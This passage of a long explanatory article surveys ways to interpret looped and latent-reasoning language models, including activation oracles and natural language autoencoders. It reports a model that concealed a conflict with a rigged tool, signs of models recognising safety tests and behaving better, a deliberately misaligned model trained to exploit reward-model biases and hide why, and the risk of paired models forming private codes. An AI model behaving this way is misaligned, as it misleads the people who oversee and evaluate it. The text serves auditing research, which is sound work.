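In an ordinary transformer, "feature 512 in layer 3" identifies a single node at each position. A looped model runs layer 3 several times with a different activation each time, so a researcher has to unroll the loop and label the node "feature 512, layer 3, loop 2". Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, a ByteDance model that runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications per token. At one position, influence can pass between 1,128 pairs of layers in a 48-layer graph (48 × 47 / 2) and 18,336 pairs in the unrolled graph (192 × 191 / 2), about 16 times as many.

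The reused weights also simplify part of the analysis. If one dictionary fits every loop, the dot product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same on each pass, and only the strength of feature $i$ changes, apart from rescaling by normalisation layers. For example, if the dot product is 0.5 and feature $i$ has strength 2 on loop 1 and 0.2 on loop 2, its contributions are 1.0 and 0.1.

Where the arrows between positions start depends on the model's design. Looped models usually store separate attention keys and values for each loop, so an arrow from an earlier token starts on the same loop it ends on. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes models that share the final loop's keys and values instead, which cuts this storage to a third with five loops, with little loss in performance. In these models, arrows from earlier tokens would start on those tokens' final loop.

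A graph of a continuous-thought model's computation needs an arrow from the last layer back to the first. Coconut on GPT-2 with six latent thoughts runs the model's 12 layers seven times, so its graph has 84 layer applications and six feedback arrows. CODI's graph must also include the small network that processes each thought.

Written tokens let researchers explain one pass at a time. Once the model has written "8", the next pass receives the same input vector for that token however the model arrived at it. A latent thought is not replaced by a fixed vector in this way, so unexplained influence can build up from pass to pass. If transcoders accounted for 90% of the influence in each pass and these fractions multiplied, they would account for only $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ of the influence along a path through all seven passes.

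Another limitation is that attribution graphs treat attention weights as fixed, so they can't show why a position attends to one latent thought rather than another. For Liang and Pan's small CODI model, a graph could show that the answer depends on both the latent thoughts and the question, but not how the model selected information from each. These extensions are proposals, and there don't seem to be any published attribution graphs that span several loops or a chain of latent thoughts.

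### When a state stops moving

Trajectory analysis needs no dictionary. It treats each hidden state as a point and measures the distance between successive points. Take a one-number state that each loop updates by

$$h \to 0.5h + 3$$

Suppose each loop multiplies the state by 0.5 and adds 3. Starting from 0, the state goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625. Starting from 20, it goes to 13, 9.5, 7.75 and 6.875. Both sequences approach 6, which is a fixed point because 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6. Each loop halves the remaining distance to 6, so the steps between successive states also halve.

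The halving comes from the 0.5 in front of $h$, which is the slope of the update rule. A fixed point is locally stable if small deviations from it shrink, which happens when the slope is between −1 and 1. The rule $h \to 1.2h - 1.2$ also has a fixed point at 6, but a state that starts at 7 moves away to 7.2 and then 7.44. Under the rule $h \to 12 - h$, a state that starts at 2 alternates between 2 and 10 forever. For a vector, the Jacobian matrix replaces the slope, and a fixed point is locally stable if the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

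Convergence shows when a computation has settled but not what it computed. Suppose the 3 in the original rule comes from a number $c$ in the question. The model could be using either of these rules:

$$h \to 0.5h + c \qquad \text{or} \qquad h \to 0.5h + \frac{c+3}{2}$$

The rule on the left settles at $2c$, so it doubles the number, and the rule on the right settles at $c + 3$. When $c$ is 3, they produce exactly the same states on every loop, so no measurement of distance can distinguish them. Changing $c$ to 5 distinguishes them, because the left rule then settles at 10 and the right rule at 8.

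A wrong answer can also be a stable fixed point. Because different starting points lead to the same final state, that state may contain no trace of intermediate results.

### How Huginn and Ouro behave

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 GSM8K problems. They measured how far each layer's state was from its state on loop 128, which they used as an approximate fixed point. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use loops settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

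After a loop settles, the state can still change from layer to layer. For example, the rule $0.5h + 3$ can be split into a layer that halves the state and a layer that adds 3. At the fixed point, the first layer turns 6 into 3 and the second turns 3 back into 6. Blayney and colleagues prove that when a whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer in it also reaches a fixed point, which can differ from layer to layer. Researchers therefore have to compare the same layer across loops, since comparing neighbouring layers would suggest that the state never settles. This cycle may also help explain why Lu and colleagues' lens readings of Huginn depended so much on which block they read.

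Some tokens' states don't settle. Geiping and colleagues, who introduced Huginn in 2025, had seen other long-run behaviour, including states that orbit or keep sliding. Blayney and colleagues find that these exceptions are rare. But they may deserve more attention than their number suggests, because a state that keeps moving could in principle encode how many loops have run, which a settled state can't do.

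Much of the difference between models comes from input injection, feeding the question's representation into every loop, like the 3 in the example. Without injection, the linear part of the update has a slope of 1 because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so old deviations don't fade. In randomly initialised 12-layer models, injection produced stable fixed points with most arrangements of the normalisation layers, while every model without it was unstable. Ouro has no injection, and its arrangement of normalisation layers was unstable even with injection.

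The trained models fit this account. The linear part of the update had a spectral radius of 0.48 in the converted Llama and 0.24 in Huginn, although the linear analysis doesn't strictly hold for Huginn because Huginn renormalises its state. In a more controlled test, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with the spectral radius set by hand. At 0.25, the model's predictions stayed consistent well beyond 16 loops, the maximum in training. At 1.0, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

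They also found that cosine similarity can wrongly suggest convergence, because it compares only the directions of two vectors. In some unstable models, the state vector grew so long that each new step barely changed its direction. The cosine similarity was then close to 1, as it would be at a fixed point, even though the state kept growing.

The distances are weak evidence of what the loops achieve, so Blayney and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states to pick the right answers to multiple-choice science questions. For Huginn, probe accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first 10 loops and then levelled off. Individual tokens can still change well after loop 10, as when Huginn corrected a digit in von Busch's addition example. If two digits have nearly equal scores, a very small movement of the state can change which one ranks higher.

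Ouro has no separate closing layers, so each loop has to end in a form that the output layer can read. In later loops, logit-lens accuracy fell in the early layers and recovered towards the end, as the model converted its word-like state into another form and then back. The lens is therefore most useful at the ends of Ouro's loops. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a looped design from 2025 for solving puzzles, is not one of the four models, and the difference between Huginn and Ouro is a good reason not to assume how it behaves.

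Some designers now build convergence into the model. The Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop* (2026) keep refining a state until another pass would barely change it, instead of running a set number of loops. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* points out that near a fixed point, the endpoint can stand in for the whole trajectory, which makes deep loops more efficient. But any intermediate reasoning steps would be in the trajectory, so someone checking them would still want to save the earlier states.

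### Do the loops share their features?

It is still an open question whether an unrolled graph can use one dictionary for every loop, but researchers could test this. *WriteSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to recurrent state, but the tests below are proposals that appear to be untried on looped language models.

One test would train a dictionary on the states from loop $r$ and use it to rebuild the states from loop $s$ at the same layer. The error, as a share of the variation in those states, is

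$$\text{error}_{r \to s} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_s - \hat{h}_s^{(r)}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_s - \bar{h}_s\|^2}$$

Here $\hat{h}_s^{(r)}$ is the state on loop $s$ rebuilt with the dictionary from loop $r$, and $\bar{h}_s$ is the average state on loop $s$. If a dictionary from loop 2 has an error of 40% on loop 3, and a dictionary trained on loop 3 has an error of 6%, the two loops probably use different directions. An error of 7% for the loop 2 dictionary would suggest that the loops share most of their directions.

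Convergence could make this test too easy to pass. Once Huginn's states have converged, loops 30 and 31 are nearly the same, so any dictionary that fits one will fit the other. It is more informative to compare early loops, or loops of a model like Ouro whose states keep changing. A high error could also come from a change in the vectors' length or average, so researchers should correct for both before concluding that the features differ.

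Another test would be to train a single dictionary on states from all the loops. To show that the loops share features, researchers would have to report how many features are active on several loops as well as the error, because the dictionary could achieve low error by reserving separate features for each loop. With a shared dictionary, they could also copy a feature's strength from loop 2 into loop 3 and see whether it has the same effect there. Separately trained dictionaries don't allow this, since feature 512 in one has no connection to feature 512 in the other.

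For continuous-thought models, an obvious approach is to train a dictionary on activations from ordinary text and apply it to latent thoughts. Average reconstruction error could be a badly misleading test of this approach. The sensitive directions that Aswal and colleagues found in Coconut's thoughts on the graph puzzles account for only about $0.026^2 \approx 0.07\%$ of a thought's squared length, so a dictionary could miss them and still account for more than 99.9% of the squared length. It would be safer to also run the remaining layers from the reconstructed state and compare the output probabilities with those from the original state. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* runs the remaining layers in this way to obtain a prediction from its transcoder's states.

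### Are neurons already readable?

Using neurons as the units would avoid the problem of matching features across loops, because a neuron in a looped layer has the same incoming and outgoing weights on every pass. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which is why researchers turned to learned dictionaries. The standard example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

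In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread this evidence. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron well known, and he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. His essay, quoted at length on the blog thezvi, argues that neurons come to respond to related inputs as they generalise. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Another responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses, which he decoded and found to contain "pr" words.

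Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole seems to mean one of a neuron's two directions of activity, positive or negative. For GPT-2 XL, the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

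With 500 neurons, the sampling error on 70% is about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look like mixtures. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". thezvi warns against reading the figures as a rise from 1.7% to 90%, since the measurements aren't comparable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has not yet published the technical paper that should accompany it.

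Nanda's other objection, which matters more for checking hidden reasoning, is that knowing each neuron's main function doesn't guarantee a complete picture of what neurons do together. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects combines with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. Similarly, in the team problem, a researcher might correctly label neurons for 8, 2 and multiplication and still not know whether the model multiplied 8 by 2.

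Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* argues that models often store even a simple quantity, such as position, along a curve. In a model of a car on a hill, moving the activation in a straight line from one position to another produced garbled output along the way. If latent thoughts store numbers this way, a list of active neurons or dictionary features might not show where on the curve a value lies.

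Researchers could test Cammarata's claim directly in a looped model, though apparently nobody has. They could describe each neuron using only its activity on loop 1, then check how well the description predicts its activity on loop 4. If the predictions fail, a neuron can need a different description on each loop even though its weights stay the same.

### Which number goes where

A list of features or neurons can show that 4 and 7 are present without showing whether the problem is 4 − 7 or 7 − 4. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, address this with a method called DISCOVER. They treat each item as a filler and its position as a role, and model an activation as

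$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a filler, $r_i$ is the vector for its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. For example, if the fillers are the numbers 4 and 7, and the roles are (1, 0) for "first" and (0, 1) for "second", then 4 − 7 becomes (4, 0) + (0, 7) = (4, 7), while 7 − 4 becomes (7, 4). Without roles, adding the fillers would give 11 for both expressions. $W$ and $b$ convert the summed vector into the model's coordinates.

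To test this, the researchers chose the roles, trained the vectors to match the activations of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, and ran the model on the formula's output in place of its own encoding of the input. They did this for six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. The average drop in accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points for each task.

The formula also allows targeted edits. For −2 + 3 × −4, the model answers −14. McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role, which should change the answer to −34. Edits of this type changed the answer as predicted 97.8% of the time, and the average over 31 types of edit was 90.3%. These edits calculate the new vector from an equation, whereas ordinary patching takes it from another run. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the same formalism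 to explain patching, and describes the difference between two patched activations as a difference in which filler belongs to which role.

Editing the activations at an item's own token was usually almost enough to replace that item with another. For moving an item to a different role, such as moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject, this local edit worked much less well than editing all the affected tokens. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over more positions than information about individual items.

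The results are less secure for arithmetic, on which most latent-reasoning studies rely. McCoy and colleagues tested whether the formula could predict combinations of fillers and roles that they had withheld from its training. It did substantially better than chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. The arithmetic edits might therefore rely partly on separately learned vectors for each number in each position, rather than on a general way of combining number and position.

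DISCOVER's approximation can also be tidier than the activation it describes, so an explanation of a model's reasoning can look clearer than the state it came from. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's activation at the full stop. It was right 71% of the time on the model's real middle-layer activations and 96% on DISCOVER's versions. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's structure is only approximately symbolic.

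All of these edits changed how the model stored the question, not an intermediate result such as the −12 that the model may compute on the way from −2 + 3 × −4 to −14. To apply the method to latent thoughts, researchers would need roles such as "result of step 1" and "result of step 2". Cywinski and colleagues' patches replaced the whole thought, but with these roles researchers could change only the second intermediate value and check whether the answer changes to match. No one seems to have tried this yet, and it would work only if the researchers guessed the right roles.

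## Models trained to describe activations in plain language

Several groups train a language model to take an activation as input and describe it in ordinary sentences. Lenses, patches and feature dictionaries instead return tokens, scores or directions, which a person has to interpret. Given the third latent thought in the team problem, a model trained to describe activations might write "the team now has 8 members". That sentence is easy to understand, but it might be false, and a fluent false sentence is harder to spot than a list of meaningless tokens.

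### From Patchscopes to Activation Oracles

The earliest of these methods date from 2024. Patchscopes, which needs no training, copies an activation into a placeholder in a new prompt and has the same model continue the text. Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a copy of the model to answer questions about activations. Its training examples come from conversations that begin with an instruction to the assistant, such as to talk like a pirate, and this instruction determines the right answer to a question like "What is the assistant's tone?"

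Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on more varied data. An oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question. For a latent thought it might be "Layer 16: ? What number is the model using?", where the question mark is the placeholder. At that position, the oracle adds the activation $v$ to its own hidden state $h$:

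$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 50, $v$ shrinks to a fifth of its length before the addition. The oracle can therefore take activations of varying lengths from different layers without a separate adjustment for each.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- LatentQA's questions about the assistant's instructions
- yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive
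- passages for which the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models whose secrets were already known. For one test, they used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a word without ever writing it. The oracle was given the activations and one direct question, and its answer counted as correct if it named the word. It was correct 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow an encoded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The oracles' training data included no activations from fine-tuned models.

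But an oracle can give the right answer without reading any hidden computation. Predicting nearby tokens teaches it to recover the surrounding text from an activation, and it can then answer from that text. Researchers call this text inversion. In the team problem, an oracle could recover the question, add 3 and 5 itself, and answer 8 even if the model under study never computed that sum.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles performed at or near chance on three tests in which text inversion can't help. When the researchers asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. A longer post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, adds that the oracle scored only 0.55 when predicting whether the model was about to answer A or B, where guessing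 gives 0.5.

A later paper, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), attributes some of these problems to the LatentQA data and the token-prediction task, and improves results by using new conversations and activations from several layers and positions. Other faults may be harder to notice. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so a concept missing from the answer may still be in the activation.

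### The round trip of a natural language autoencoder

An oracle's question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking no question. Their method, developed at Anthropic, also needs no examples with known answers during its main training phase. Each training step is a round trip from a vector to text and back:

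1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers take its activation $h$ at one position, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers. They scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a modified copy of the target model, receives $h$ in place of a word's input vector and writes a description $z$, typically four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer $h$ came from, reads only $z$ and produces a vector $\hat h$.
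4. Training adjusts both copies to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$.

The quantity they minimise is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2$$

The reconstructor can learn to rebuild the activation $h$ from its description by ordinary regression. Because the verbalizer writes discrete words, it learns by reinforcement learning instead, with $-\|h-\hat h\|^2$ as its reward, where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Suppose it writes three descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructions have errors of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Training then makes the first description more likely and the third less likely.

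Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the autoencoder's error divided by the error from guessing the average activation every time. If those errors are 0.15 and 0.50, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

Two untrained copies of the target model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on summaries. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read text snippets and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. This warm start brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for autoencoders built for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style. The descriptions are readable because of the warm start and the penalty, since the reconstruction objective alone would reward any text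 that the reconstructor can turn back into the right vector.

The descriptions also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore measure progress during training, but they don't show that the autoencoder finds anything a reader of the text would miss.

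### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

In the audit before Opus 4.6's release, researchers used the method on a harder problem. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched, and in one case before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to look for training examples with a translated prompt and an untranslated answer, and they found some.

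In another case, the model had to use a code tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that stored answer. Attribution graphs, a separate method, also gave evidence of this hidden calculation, with features for "ends in 91" active while the model was still reading the problem.

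The most important findings concern safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In a simulated blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often the descriptions referred to a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model grade the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response. They flagged a transcript if at least one description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench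 Verified, and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

A transcript is flagged if any of its 50 descriptions is flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and these errors were independent, it would wrongly flag $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 5\%$ of transcripts. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such errors are rare, because the same procedure ran on those too. The method can also miss cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than checking the model's own writing did, probably because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant sentence.

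Nobody can observe directly whether the model treats a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure moved as expected in three comparisons:

- It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use.
- It rose on all six evaluations they tried when they steered the activations toward a "this is a test" direction, and fell when they steered away from it.
- It fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations whose prompts they rewrote to be more realistic, although several of these differences were within the noise.

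In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they object to calling it a belief. A state that responds to artificial wording or benchmark formatting would move in the same direction in all three comparisons. The steering result is especially weak evidence, because adding a "test" direction to an activation should produce descriptions that mention tests, whatever the unsteered activation contained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

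### The auditing game

In an auditing game, researchers already know the hidden fact, so they can check whether an auditor finds it. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier team had deliberately misaligned. It was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed preferences of the reward models that score answers during training, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models.

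According to Anthropic, auditors with the autoencoder won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the target model's training data. Without the autoencoder, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found descriptions that attributed the chocolate to known reward-model biases.

This is an improvement, but at least 85% of investigations with the autoencoder still missed the root cause. An audit that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a model has no hidden problems. When auditors could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the invented study quickly, and the autoencoder didn't help. It also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases, but not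 the idea of exploiting a reward model.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented study. Some of the words in its descriptions could have come from those weights instead of the activation. An auditor who wants to expose the secret may not care about the source, but someone checking whether a particular activation contains a 16 needs to know it.

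### What a good reconstruction shows

Suppose a model gets from 8 to 16 by adding 8 to itself, but the verbalizer always describes this state as "multiplying 8 by 2". The reconstructor learns to turn that phrase into the right vector. The reconstruction is then perfect and the verbalizer gets the full reward, even though its description of the method is false. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that reconstruction requires a description that identifies the activation, but not one that explains what the activation does.

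*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from Chalnev's system were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Further training doesn't necessarily close the gap. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to answer maths problems immediately. A judge then checked whether descriptions of the model's final state mentioned a plausible solution method, though this may not be the method the model used. Results on this and every other test improved over the first 100 training iterations. After that, the descriptions mentioned plausible methods less often, although the reconstructions kept getting better. They suggest that information about the method may improve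 the reconstruction too little to be included in a short description.

Like sparse autoencoders, models that describe activations in plain language are particularly prone to missing small but important parts of a vector. A reconstruction that explains 60 to 80% of the variance could entirely miss the few sensitive directions that Aswal and colleagues found in Coconut's thoughts.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones. But the effect was too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were true.

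### Invented details

False claims are common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. One description of a rhyme about a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. A description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. False claims are usually related to the text, as in the second example, and descriptions are more accurate about broad themes than about names or quotations.

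Based on these patterns, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for themes, trusting a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens, and treating the result as a hypothesis to test by other means. Their accuracy figures all come from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, so they don't know how often claims about the model's reasoning are false. The advice is less helpful for arithmetic, because a theme such as "the model is adding up team members" leaves out the number, and a number such as "16" is the kind of detail the verbalizer tends to invent.

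Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the errors by rewarding true claims directly. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they added the reward only for the last 50 iterations, which made claims about the text substantially more accurate. But the judge compared claims with the text and its likely continuations and ignored claims about the model's inner state, so the reward did not directly correct the claims that matter most for hidden reasoning.

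### Private codes and copied text

Since the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code in which word order or odd phrasing carries information that a human reader can't see. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code in the finished autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. The writing still got worse during training, and the researchers think enough training would probably produce a code.

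Paraphrasing can't detect the false description "multiplying 8 by 2", because the description keeps its meaning when translated into French. The test rules out some hidden channels between the two modules, but it doesn't show that the descriptions passed between them are true.

A verbalizer can also take a shortcut by quoting the original text, which helps the reconstructor a good deal without revealing anything about the model's processing. Bazzani and Mossing found that a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text reached a score of 0.64. One of their experimental verbalizers, which took in activations from 12 positions, quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version, but they found no sign that the copying had hurt its results on most tests.

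The paper's best evidence that the descriptions do more than restate the text comes from traits that Qwen3-8B is poor at reporting, such as an essay writer's native language. With nearly every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the information. The descriptions helped because they stated something that Qwen3-8B had apparently picked up but couldn't report.

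### Editing a description

A more direct test of a description is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match, much as patching tests a lens reading. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

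$$\Delta = \hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}}$$

They then steered the model with $\Delta$. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it did work on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

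The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually answered with an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without adding any number, and steered the model with the resulting vector. It then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector.

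Šekrst and Geld think this still falls short of showing a belief, since the model might respond to the vector as it would to being told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. This objection is less serious for checking hidden steps, because if changing a 16 to a 20 changes the answer accordingly, the value has a role in the calculation, whether or not it counts as a belief. The reward experiment is also fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

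### First attempts on latent thoughts

All the autoencoders described so far were applied to ordinary transformers. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describes an informal attempt to train an oracle on CODI's latent thoughts. The attempt had little success, and the oracle's answers were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle would give the final answer, a number such as 72, probably because all its training tasks involved the final answer. Better tasks are hard to construct because they require correct descriptions of latent thoughts, which nobody has.

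In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got much better results by asking narrower questions. They trained a LatentQA-style reader with 1.7 billion parameters on thoughts from a CODI model built on GPT-2. The reader chose the model's final answer from four options 76.8% of the time. Guessing gives 25%, and a reader that received zeros in place of the thoughts scored 35.9%, because the options themselves reveal something about the answer. An untrained Patchscope scored 24.5%.

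The reader also predicted whether a given number appeared in the reference solution, with 76.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For the team problem, the correct response is to accept 16 and reject a number from another problem's solution. Rejecting 15, which is 3 × 5, would be a better test, because a thought that only stored the question's numbers would help less. Wang and colleagues also built a small reader that scores the candidates without writing any text. Its accuracy was within a percentage point of the language model's, and it used several hundred times less computation, so generating sentences seems to add little when the possible answers are known in advance.

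### An autoencoder for latent thoughts or loops

No one seems to have published a natural language autoencoder trained on latent thoughts or on the states of a looped model, so this is a proposal. The method is appealing because its main training phase avoids the obstacle that stopped iter.ca, the need for correct descriptions. The warm start still needs them, though. If researchers used the written solutions for this, the verbalizer might learn to produce textbook steps whatever the thought contained. It would be safer to do the warm start on the model's activations from ordinary text and use only reconstruction for the latent thoughts.

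This might work, because autoencoders can tolerate some change in the target model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that reconstruction worsened only slightly on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), models were fine-tuned to keep a word secret, and unchanged verbalizers named that word at 14 to 27% of positions. Learning to reason in vectors is a larger change than learning to keep a secret, so the autoencoder would still need training on the latent thoughts themselves. A copy of GPT-2 would also write poor descriptions, so researchers would probably need a larger verbalizer with an adapter, as in Wang and colleagues' reader.

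Compute is less of a problem when auditing latent thoughts than in ordinary audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens, while describing six latent thoughts takes only about 3,000. But with so few activations, researchers can't easily check whether a claim recurs at neighbouring positions.

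Using a verbalizer on a looped model requires choosing which loops' states it should describe. Bazzani and Mossing's improved verbalizer takes in activations from 28 layers at once, and a looped version could likewise take in the states from every loop. However, their reconstructor has to rebuild only one layer's activations, and they suspect that the description may leave out information from other layers if it doesn't help with that one. Similarly, if training rewards reconstructing the state from loop 4, the description could leave out an intermediate result that exists only in loop 2. Each loop's state should therefore be the reconstruction target in some of the training examples.

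The first check would compare the descriptions with known intermediate values. Correct solutions are a weak test, since a verbalizer that recovers the question can calculate 8 and 16 itself. Wrong answers are more informative because if the model answers 26, for example, it may have reached 18 instead of 16, and 18 would be hard to produce from the question alone. Descriptions of a pause-token model's states would show how much of the result depends on feedback.

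The second check would be to edit a description. If the fifth thought's description contains "16", researchers could change it to "20", steer the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the two descriptions, and see whether the answer changes from 24 to 28. Because 28 doesn't appear in the edited description, steering couldn't produce that answer just by promoting a word from the text. For comparison, researchers should also try random vectors of the same length and edits to irrelevant words.

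A positive result would be strong evidence that the description had found a value the model uses, but a negative result would be harder to interpret. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that steering continuous thoughts barely changed the text that followed, even when probes could decode the relevant information from them. Before interpreting a negative result, researchers would therefore need to show that patching a real thought from another problem into the same position changes the answer.

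## Checking hidden steps: what could replace step-wise validation

Suppose a lens finds a 16 in the fifth latent thought of a model solving the team problem. The written line "8 × 2 = 16" would show both the operation and the result, so a checker would only have to do the multiplication. With only the 16, the checker has to work out which step produced it, whether that step is correct, and whether the model uses the result.

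### How people and programs check written steps

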